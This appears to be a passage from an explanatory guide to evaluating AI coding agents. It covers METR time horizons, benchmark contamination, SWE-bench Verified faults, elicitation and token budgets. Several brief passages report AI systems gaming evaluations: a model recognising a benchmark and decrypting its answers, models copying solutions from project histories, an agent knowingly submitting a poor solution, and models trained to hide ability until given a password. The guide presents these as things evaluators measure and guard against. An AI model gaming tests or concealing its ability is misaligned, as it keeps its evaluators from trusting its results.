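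The reweighted figure is less precise because it relies heavily on the 60 long tasks. If all the tasks are independent, the margin of error grows from about 5 points either way to about 8. It would have been about 6 with 60 short tasks and 140 long ones. It therefore helps to define the population before choosing the suite.

The calculation also assumes that long tasks in the suite are about as hard for the model as long jobs at the firm, and it cannot correct for kinds of work the suite leaves out. Suppose a fifth of the firm's jobs involve judging how a page looks on screen, and the suite has no such tasks. If the 48 per cent rate holds for the other jobs, the overall rate could be anywhere from 38 to 58 per cent. The firm can narrow that range only by testing the model on some of these visual jobs.

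### How the choice of tasks moved METR's results

In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73 and removing 15. METR also corrected the descriptions or human completion times of 53 others. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human completion times for only five of these and estimated the rest.

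On the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from about 2.3 hours to 3.6, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. METR had also changed its testing software, but this explained relatively little of the differences. Most of the new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals, but the trend became steeper, as the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had updated the pool without rigid selection criteria.

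In its March analysis of the statistical model, METR named the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. It also recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15 per cent of tasks that were public. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10 per cent, but that of Claude Opus 4.6, then the longest, fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

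Removing the public tasks, which Opus 4.6 may have seen in training, also removed a kind of work, because they included all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems about making something run faster or better. On four of these tasks, the previous model, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in 0 to 50 per cent of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100 per cent.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks, and the model also did well on other optimisation problems. METR suspects that the fall shows how far a few tasks can move a horizon. This seems the more likely explanation, but the comparison cannot confirm it because the suite had no private RE-Bench tasks. Someone who wants to know about optimisation research should keep the five tasks in. For a claim about software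 work in general, it is a problem that a handful of tasks could add almost five hours to the horizon.

### Training towards the test

*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about the original suite, argues that developers train on the same kinds of task that METR uses. During 2025 the leading models' horizons lay between one and four hours, and the post counts only 14 tasks of that length. The topics were public, and most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. Developers had commercial reasons to train on both, so they could raise their models' horizons without meaning to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60 per cent of the tasks between one and two hours but none of the six between two and four hours. Most of those six were security contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training on security.

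Commenters replied that the growth in horizons went back six years and also appeared in other datasets, so it did not depend on 14 tasks. METR later enlarged its suite, which partly addressed the complaint about the number of tasks. The concern about their subject matter remains, and one of the original paper's authors agreed in the comments that the limited number and distribution of tasks were among the main reasons for caution.

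Skill gained through targeted training can still be real. If the firm's work were machine-learning engineering, a model trained heavily on such tasks might suit it very well. The criticism applies to broader claims, because progress on heavily trained tasks may be faster than progress elsewhere. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites research in which optimising for one coding benchmark improved results on other tests only to a limited extent. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, warns that this gap can arise even if developers act in good faith. When many teams try to improve on the same benchmark, they keep the techniques that suit it.

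An evaluator can test for this by altering familiar tasks. MaxxBench, a benchmark by Lo and Lo, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks and updates the grading tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison with two recent Chinese models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 per cent on the original tasks to 62.5 on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0.

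Some of the fall may have occurred because the alterations made the tasks harder for every model. Running a model that finished training before the original tasks existed would help measure this effect. If that model lost only three points while the newer models lost 13 to 16, familiarity with the original tasks would be the natural explanation for most of the difference.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test tasks or their answers. The model is then like Kevin judging vases he has already seen with their labels. The model's record of correct answers is accurate, but it is weak evidence of how the model will do on new tasks.

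In a controlled experiment, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a small open model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3 per cent, compared with 42.5 per cent when trained on 15,000 clean examples instead. The gain was uneven, at 18 points on one mathematics competition and zero on another. Training on 1.2 million clean examples gave an even higher average, 61.2 per cent, so a high score alone does not show that a model has seen the test.

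Very little exposure to a test may be enough to distort a model's results on it. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that including one copy of a mathematics test in the training data reduced a model's prediction error on that test below the lowest level expected from ordinary training. The models had at most 344 million parameters, and far larger ones may behave differently.

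Outsiders can rarely search the training data, because most leading developers do not publish it, but they can look for text that a model could only have remembered. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. Over many runs it reproduced 96 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, with their reference solutions, in one case copying a spelling mistake.

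When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marked every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place among the four models to last. Two of the others lost only 1.3 and 1.5 points. The adjustment is deliberately severe, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score fell from 100 per cent to 3.7, but it solved all six of the problems it did not reproduce. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the published figures imply that it solved about 86 per cent of the questions it did not reproduce and 92 per cent of those it did. It may also have memorised some of the questions it did not reproduce. The 16.6 points that ERNIE lost are therefore the part of its score that is open to doubt, and memorisation may account for considerably fewer of them.

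Hidden grading rules can provide similar evidence. One task in Terminal-Bench is to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and its hidden tests check four vocal ranges that are not in the instructions. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four when asked for the instructions. While solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules in nine of 63 tasks, compared with one of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. An AI judge made those counts, so they may include some lucky guesses.

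Altered, private and fresh tasks each provide a way to test for contamination, but all of them need a fair comparison:

- **Altered tasks** keep the underlying problem but change its wording, values or requirements. *Test of Time* (2025) reports that earlier studies consistently found lower scores on variants. The evaluator has to check that the variants are no harder.
- **Private tasks** reduce exposure, since neither the questions nor the solutions are public. They should match the public ones in subject and difficulty, which METR's comparison could not ensure for RE-Bench.
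- **Fresh tasks** did not exist when the model was trained, though their source material may have. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) asked three leading models to reconstruct the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which are hard to deduce from the question. They managed this far less often with newly generated questions than with existing benchmarks.

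Difficulty is a particular problem with fresh tasks. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, an established coding benchmark, and zero on the newer DeepSWE. VentureBeat treats this as a sign that the older score may have been inflated, but a small model would also score zero if DeepSWE were too hard for it.

A model with web access can also find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. Keeping the answers out of the training data would not prevent this, so evaluators have to control what the model can access. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes each project's later version history, which contains the human solution.

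### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older set and kept 500. The tests that check a model's code fixes are hidden from it. The benchmark became a standard measure of progress in coding. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty grading. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that the task didn't describe.

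OpenAI audited tasks that a model often failed, so the 59 per cent fault rate among them does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If those tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model that solved all the others would score about 84 per cent, and the leading score was already 80.9 per cent.

The second reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One depended on a setting called "edit_only" that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three sometimes reproduced the original repair or details of the task text, and Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID. OpenAI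 concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure during training, but it did not estimate how many points came from that exposure.

An audit of failures can only find tests that are too strict. *SWE-ABS* (2026) looked for tests that were too lenient by writing plausible but wrong repairs that passed, then adding tests to catch them. It strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks, and the success rates of the top five agents fell by an average of 14.6 points. Both faults were therefore common, and one cannot tell whether the reported score was too high or too low without correcting both.

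OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Even so, a score above 70 per cent is possible because some of the broken tasks have tests that let incomplete work pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

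Both benchmarks drew on work that programmers had done for other purposes. People on a project could settle an unclear request by talking to each other, and they wrote tests to check a particular change. OpenAI now favours tasks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. These tasks will fit the grading better but may resemble ordinary work less, so a firm would still have to compare them with its own jobs.

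### Whether a test measures the ability it names

Even a benchmark with sound grading and no contamination can measure something other than what its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Reuel's *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* discusses GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic presented a score of 87 per cent on it as evidence of "graduate level reasoning". Someone else might take the same score to mean that the model can write a research paper, or that it can help with school homework.

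These claims need different evidence. The homework claim needs questions that cover the school syllabus. The research paper claim needs evidence that models with higher GPQA scores write better papers. The reasoning claim needs an account of what graduate-level reasoning consists of and how the questions draw on it. Reuel doubts that GPQA can support the reasoning claim, because it covers only three subjects and a model can choose the right option without reasoning.

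The ADeLe Team, a research group, checked 14 benchmarks in this way. It rated their questions by the demands they place on 18 abilities, such as attention, comprehension and several kinds of knowledge, and compared the abilities each benchmark was claimed to measure with those it did measure. The best match was 40 per cent, for SciBench, a science benchmark. Nine of the 14 scored zero, including one named "Reasoning".

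A benchmark with a zero may still measure other abilities well. The percentages also depend on the team's list of abilities, and a coarser list would probably produce more matches. They are still a good reason to read a sample of the questions before relying on a benchmark's name.

### Signs that a suite does not support the claim

Some warning signs are visible in a published result, and others take a short calculation:

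- The benchmark's documentation does not explain why its tasks represent the ability in its name. Reuel found that many benchmarks leave this out.
- A common kind of job has only a few tasks in the suite. Even if a model failed all of five such tasks, its true success rate on them could be as high as 45 per cent.
- The conclusion changes when the evaluator leaves out one family of tasks or one source of them.
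- Reasonable changes to the grading reorder the models. With the stricter tests in *SWE-ABS*, all of the top 30 agents changed rank, and the leader fell to fifth.
- Models already solve nearly everything in the suite. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the useful information then lies in the few tasks that are still hard and uncontaminated, so the overall average can hide it.
- Only the developer can inspect the tasks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, gives the example of GPT-5.5's score of 73.1 per cent on an internal OpenAI benchmark called Expert-SWE. OpenAI disclosed nothing about its composition, so a buyer cannot tell what kind of work the score represents.

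## Finding out how much better the system could have done

The firm's 70 per cent success rate came from one way of running the model. With a clearer prompt, better tools or more computing power, the model might have solved more of the 200 tasks. Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get a system's best performance, and it explains much of the difference between two track records for the same model.

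Each part of the set-up limits the model in a different way. The prompt affects how the model understands the task and whether it plans before acting. The scaffold determines whether the model can run its code, see the error message and try again. Further training can remove habits such as stopping to ask an absent user for approval. The token budget caps how much text the model may read and write on one attempt, and the attempt ends when the budget runs out, even if the model was close to a solution.

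Luck and shortcuts aside, a score from limited effort is a lower bound on the model's best score, because an evaluator who finds nothing better can always go back to the original set-up. The score alone does not show how large the gap is. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that evaluators cannot tell from a pass rate whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of work would help.

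In 2023, researchers were already trying to measure this gap, and they called such improvements "post-training enhancements". *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research that found gains comparable to using five to twenty times as much computing in training. An early set of resources from METR included a short report on the "safety margin" that evaluators might add for future enhancements. A standard margin would be hard to defend now, because in AISI's recent tests extra computing sometimes made almost no difference and sometimes multiplied a model's time horizon by seven.

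### Tuning on some tasks and testing on others

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks and reports the best score. If the model has a 50 per cent chance of passing each task with every prompt, the best of the 20 scores will average about 63 per cent through luck alone. The evaluator therefore has to tune the set-up on one group of tasks, then test it unchanged on different tasks.

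NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, calls a failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the tasks into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of two to five tasks, for trying things out by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks, for comparing prompts, settings and tools
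- an evaluation set, typically 20 to 30 per cent, which nobody looks at until the set-up is final.

The firm's reviewers have already read all 200 transcripts, so it can use those tasks only for exploring and tuning. The final test needs new tasks from new families, because a prompt tuned on four faults in a program will probably help with a fifth fault in the same program. Sixty new tasks would satisfy the rule of thumb. But if they form 12 families with the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, they provide only as much information as 20 independent tasks, and a score of 75 per cent would have an interval of about 53 to 89. The firm should therefore choose the size of the evaluation set by the precision it needs.

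Freezing the set-up means recording the model version, prompt, scaffold, tools, budget and reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers). NAAIMES adds the provider, because the same model can have different abilities depending on which company serves it. For instance, a provider can shorten the text the model can take in or store the model's numbers less precisely. Quickly comparing the model's scores on the exploratory set with published scores can reveal that it is being served badly.

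In its July 2025 protocol, AISI also asks for a suitable baseline and a pilot study. Without a baseline, a score of 80 per cent after tuning does not show how much the tuning contributed. AISI's researchers report ideas that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues do not repeat the failures. AISI describes elicitation as partly a craft and says its methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. A set-up tuned for one model may therefore put another at a disadvantage.

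### Failures unrelated to ability

A held-out score can still be too low for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. METR (2024) published guidelines for estimating what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all of it. The guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could fix them.

| Failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
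|---|---|---|
| Spurious: an easy fix works for nearly any task | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses | Fixes it, even on the held-out tasks |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Tries to fix it during tuning, then lets any remaining failures stand |
| Trade-off: a fix helps here but may do harm elsewhere | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Decides during tuning which of the two treatments above to apply |

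A bad habit counts as spurious if it recurs in mostly the same direction and an attentive person without special expertise could notice and correct it. For example, regularly giving up with most of the budget left is spurious, but sometimes overestimating and sometimes underestimating how many tokens an approach will take is a real limitation of the model.

Tuning can stop once the evaluator has fixed all the spurious failures and dealt with every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing as old ones go away, it can stop once the evaluator has dealt with the five most important causes. The evaluator then runs the held-out tasks and reads the failures. For a spurious failure, METR allows three remedies: repairing the fault and rerunning the task, correcting the model's mistake and letting it continue, or counting the run as a success. Counting the run as a success assumes that the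 model would have finished the task, so it adds a projection to the track record. The firm should rerun the task, as it did after its tool crashed.

METR wrote the guidelines for dangerous abilities, where a developer may want a low score, so it says evaluators must not choose which runs to exclude or repeat in order to reduce the total. A vendor selling a coding assistant wants a high score, so a buyer should be just as strict about repeats that raise it.

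A score on held-out tasks far below the score on the tuning tasks suggests that the set-up fits the tuning tasks too closely. Frequent failures on easy tasks suggest that the elicitation was poor. METR described its recommendations as reasoned guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. The recommendations may fail to uncover ability that a model deliberately withholds. An evaluator can check for this weakness by applying the procedure to a model trained to hide its ability until it sees a password.

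### Comparing scaffolds

Critics have suspected that METR's time horizons are too low because it uses its own scaffolds. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* calls this software "almost certainly worse" than Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this suspicion in February.

METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It had measured GPT-5 with Triframe, in which one copy of the model gives strategic advice, others propose actions, and still others rate the proposals. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. To compare the time horizons, it recalculated them from many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe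 in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The transcripts suggest why the commercial products did no better. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help when there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. People normally check on these products as they work, but in METR's tasks the model works alone. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much a programmer could get out of Claude Code by answering its questions and correcting its mistakes.

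Opus 4.5 was still improving in Claude Code as it approached its limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million and found that the time horizon barely changed. METR had not tested GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for the Codex scaffold, but doubted that it would more than double the horizon. A smaller increase could still be considerable, and a comparison of two models from 2025 cannot show how much the scaffold matters for models from late 2026.

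More elaborate scaffolds can also lower performance. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, having a central agent coordinate others improved performance by 80.9 per cent on tasks that can be split into parallel parts, such as financial reasoning. But every multi-agent setup reduced performance, by 39 to 70 per cent, on reasoning that has to proceed step by step. Evaluators therefore have to test a scaffold on the relevant kind of task before assuming that it brings out the model's best performance.

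### Raising the token budget

METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that most models stopped improving far below their token limits. But in March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI and the security company Irregular had rerun some of their private cybersecurity tests, raising the limits to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. The recent models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose above 10 million tokens.

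McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended AISI's work to other subjects. They tested three generations of models from each of two developers: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Every model used the same ReAct-style scaffold and was run ten times on each task. In five of those runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. In the other five, it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

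The models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and a run counted as a success if any of them was correct. When the text grew too long for a model to take in, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. A separate model ended the run when three answers in a row meant the same thing. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept these methods simple, so their results are lower bounds too.

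| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain beyond the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
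| HealthBench (Hard) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so each one is worth more than eight percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's earlier cybersecurity data. The data covered ten models on 71 exercises with up to 50 million tokens, and five models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack, with up to 100 million. All ten models were still improving on the exercises when their token budget ran out.

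AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises the same programme of work, reports a much larger gain for software, with scores on the two software benchmarks rising by about 25 per cent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The table shows little of this because it starts from the top of the usual range, after most of the rise has happened. Evaluators who stop at 1 million tokens on these benchmarks therefore miss a lot, though the larger token budgets used in published evaluations miss very little.

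AISI's 80 per cent time horizons in cybersecurity depended heavily on the token budget. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget.

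### Why the longest tasks run out first

A task that takes a person longer usually takes a model more tokens. AISI compared human completion times for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 cybersecurity exercises with the fewest tokens any model had needed to succeed at each. The number of tokens rose roughly as the human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. On this trend, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs between five and ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary a great deal around it.

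Suppose the firm allows 2 million tokens per attempt, and the model needs at least 500,000 for a typical one-hour job. AISI's relationship implies that an eight-hour job needs about 2.1 million to 4 million. The model then gets a full attempt at every one-hour job but runs out of tokens on typical eight-hour jobs, however capable it is. A time horizon fitted to those results would reflect the firm's token limit as well as the model's ability. The Last Ones would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

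Token use can rise because tasks are longer, not because the model is wasting effort. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more tokens on the same task from taking on a larger one. Someone who pays a contractor for 20 hours on a 20-hour job isn't paying for extra care, and a model likewise uses more tokens when a task has more steps. To find out whether more tokens improve performance, an evaluator has to vary the token budget while keeping the tasks the same.

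### HealthBench and other ways of spending tokens

HealthBench tests answers in medical conversations, and all six models stopped improving on it within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or testing an attack. A model giving medical advice can't check its answers this way. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may have lacked the necessary knowledge, the grading may have been unable to detect improvement, or the scaffold may have been unsuitable.

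Hardly any of the HealthBench runs came near 10 million tokens, and nearly all ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers. The plateau therefore shows that the models had run out of new answers under this procedure. A different procedure might have kept them working productively.

Other ways of using the budget did raise the HealthBench scores. McFadyen and colleagues set a pass mark and counted the conversations in which a model reached it. Counting the best of several submissions instead of the first raised the result by about 14 points. Dividing one large budget among ten separate runs, and counting a success if any of them passed, raised the rate from 50 to 78 per cent. Both methods rely on the grader to pick the best answer. A patient cannot do that, and the models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

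Separate runs helped much less on the software and mathematics benchmarks, where a model needs a long stretch of work to make progress. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models did worse when the same budget was split across ten runs. The best way to use tokens can also change with the size of the budget. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. With 1,000 tokens, producing several answers and keeping the best solved 80 per cent, while revising one answer in response to feedback solved 58 per cent. With 5,000 tokens, the figures were 78 and 93 per cent. Fifteen tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but the example shows why a flat curve for one method is weak evidence about another.

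### Predicting expensive runs from cheap ones

In AISI's cybersecurity tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the average success rate by about the same number of points. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the next five points would require another 50 million tokens per attempt, so predicting the result without running the attempts would be very useful.

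In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain the smooth average by looking at individual tasks. On any one task, the number of tokens a model needs varies fairly little from run to run on a logarithmic scale, so its success rate climbs from low to high over a limited range of budgets. The average rises steadily because this climb happens at different budgets for different tasks. If ten tasks in a suite became solvable between 1 million and 2 million tokens, ten more between 2 million and 4 million, and so on, the average would rise in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Once the suite ran out of such tasks, the average would flatten even if the model could do harder work.

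In one study, 20 runs, each stopped at 1 million tokens, were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. This short version used at most 20 million tokens, while the full evaluation allowed up to 50 million for each of five runs on each of 107 tasks, or nearly 27 billion in total. But new models also solved tasks that earlier ones had not, and these successes were hard to predict. Evaluators can therefore use short runs to tell which of two models is better, but they need much longer runs to tell whether either will complete a particular long task.

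*EdgeBench* (2026) found a similar contrast over long runs. Five models each worked on 134 tasks, with three 12-hour runs per task. A simple S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time fitted the averages well, but the curves for single tasks varied widely. The firm could reasonably use short runs to estimate how many more of its jobs the system would complete with a larger budget, but it would have to run the jobs to find out which jobs those were.

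### When to stop

An evaluator can raise the budget until the curve is flat, but has to decide what counts as flat. McFadyen and colleagues compare the success rate y at the largest budget B with the rate at half that budget:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The growth rate g is the gain in percentage points that a tenfold increase in tokens would bring at the current pace. If the success rate is 58.5 per cent at 5 million tokens and 60 per cent at 10 million, g is about 5, so the score is still a lower bound. Growth is called weak when g is below 1.

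In a small test, a single late success can decide whether the curve counts as flat under that threshold. With 71 exercises and five runs each, a g of 1 corresponds to about one extra success in 355 runs. It also helps to check how the failed runs ended. On Terminal-Bench, about a third of the runs without feedback used up their whole budget, which is a good reason to try a larger budget.

Most such curves come from one set of long runs in which the evaluator noted when each success occurred. *OpenRUA* (2026), a test of AI agents that control robots, warns that its curves show when recorded runs succeeded, not how an agent would work if told to stay within a smaller budget. An agent that knew it had few tokens might skip some checks and finish sooner. *OpenRUA* did use separate runs to compare levels of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 62.5 per cent of 200 attempts at medium effort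 and 69.0 per cent of 200 at high effort. If the attempts were independent, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish anything, falls as successes appear, and rises again when the extra tokens go mostly into hopeless runs. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone buying work, but the model may perform much better with a larger one. If 20 of 100 attempts succeed at $5 per attempt, each success costs $25. If 50 of 100 succeed at $20 per attempt, each success costs $40, but the model has solved more than twice as much. An evaluator asking what a determined attacker could achieve should therefore keep raising the budget past the point where the cost per success is lowest.

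Evaluators also have to decide how many times to repeat each task. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a program, optstop, that stops repeating tasks when the range of plausible values for a score is narrow enough or has stopped changing. In AISI's tests, it cut the planned number of runs by between 57 and 97 per cent with little effect on the scores. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent, because finding one rare success may be the purpose of a safety test. The program bases stopping on the uncertainty in the score, which avoids the bias that would come from stopping as soon as the score reached a hoped-for value.

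### Effort that overstates ability

Some elicitation does part of the task for the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct, but only 9 without this feedback. A programmer can give the same kind of feedback if tests show whether the code works, but someone who asks a hard academic question usually can't, because they would need to know a good deal about the right answer to recognize a wrong one.

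Hints in the prompt can have a similar effect. METR's guidelines allow the evaluator to add information that helps with tasks in general, such as the date or an explanation of the tools, but they count it as a real failure if the model lacks a fact that matters only to one task. The firm could apply the same rule by asking whether it would put a sentence into the prompt for every job. It could then include "Run the tests before you submit", but not "the fault is in the payments module" unless the person assigning the job would normally know that. Internet access can also help with the work, but the US standards agency NIST warns that it can lead an agent to published solutions.

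Very large budgets are often more realistic than they sound. AISI's cybersecurity runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60, far less than paying a specialist for a task of several hours. Weeks of expert tuning for a handful of tasks are harder to justify, unless the people the claim is about would do the same. NAAIMES says elicitation need only aim for the level of ability the evaluation is about, not the highest possible score. AISI similarly considers the skills, knowledge and computing resources that different kinds of attacker would have.

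| Claim | Effort that fits it |
|---|---|
| The model will do these jobs at our firm | The firm's own tools, instructions and spending limit, with one submission unless automatic tests can pick out a correct one |
| Someone could build a product that does these jobs | Thorough tuning by people who know the model, held-out tasks, and a budget that customers would pay for |
| A well-funded attacker could use the model for this | Large budgets, many attempts, and removal of refusals or further training where the attacker could manage it |
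| One model is more capable than another | The same grading, the same range of budgets, and equal care in tuning each model |

Suppose the firm's model solves 70 per cent of its tasks with the usual tools and 2 million tokens, 78 per cent of held-out tasks after tuning, and 90 per cent with 50 million tokens and a message after every wrong answer. A manager planning next month's work should use the 70 per cent figure, or the 78 per cent figure if the firm adopts the tuned set-up. The 90 per cent figure applies only to jobs for which the firm has automatic tests to supply the message and is willing to pay for the tokens.

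## Predicting success on tasks the system has not attempted

Suppose the firm has chosen the set-up that solved 70 per cent of its 200 programming tasks and now wants to know whether the model will succeed at particular jobs it has never attempted. The 70 per cent is a fair forecast for a job picked at random from the same work, but a poor one for a two-day job if most of the 200 tasks took an hour. It also cannot help a manager decide which jobs to hand over, because it is the same for every job.

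A better forecast uses information about the task that is available in advance. Evaluators can place tasks on a single scale of difficulty, such as the time a person needs, and fit a curve of success against it. They can also rate how much each task demands of several abilities and compare those ratings with a profile of the model's abilities. A third method is to train a program on past results to learn which features of a task go with success. Evaluators can test any of these methods by holding back some past results and trying to predict them from the rest.

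### From task length to a success rate

METR's time horizon comes from a curve over one measure of difficulty, the time *t* that a human expert needs for the task. METR assumes that the probability of success is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The logarithms are natural ones, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is easier to see from the odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

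p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. If β is 0.6, doubling the length cuts them by about a third. Solving for t gives the p-horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed with probability p:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A model with a 50 per cent horizon (h) of 12 hours and a slope (β) of 0.6 would have an 80 per cent horizon of 12 × (1/0.8 − 1)^(1/0.6) hours, or about 71 minutes. Its odds of completing a 48-hour task would be (12/48)^0.6, or 0.44, which is a probability of about 30 per cent. A second model with the same 50 per cent horizon but a steeper curve would have a longer 80 per cent horizon and a lower chance of completing the 48-hour task.

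| Prediction | β = 0.6 | β = 1 | Position relative to METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 71 minutes | 3 hours | Well inside the range |
| 99% horizon | 20 seconds | 7 minutes | Inside the range, but it depends on rare failures |
| Success on a 48-hour task | 30% | 20% | Beyond the longest task |

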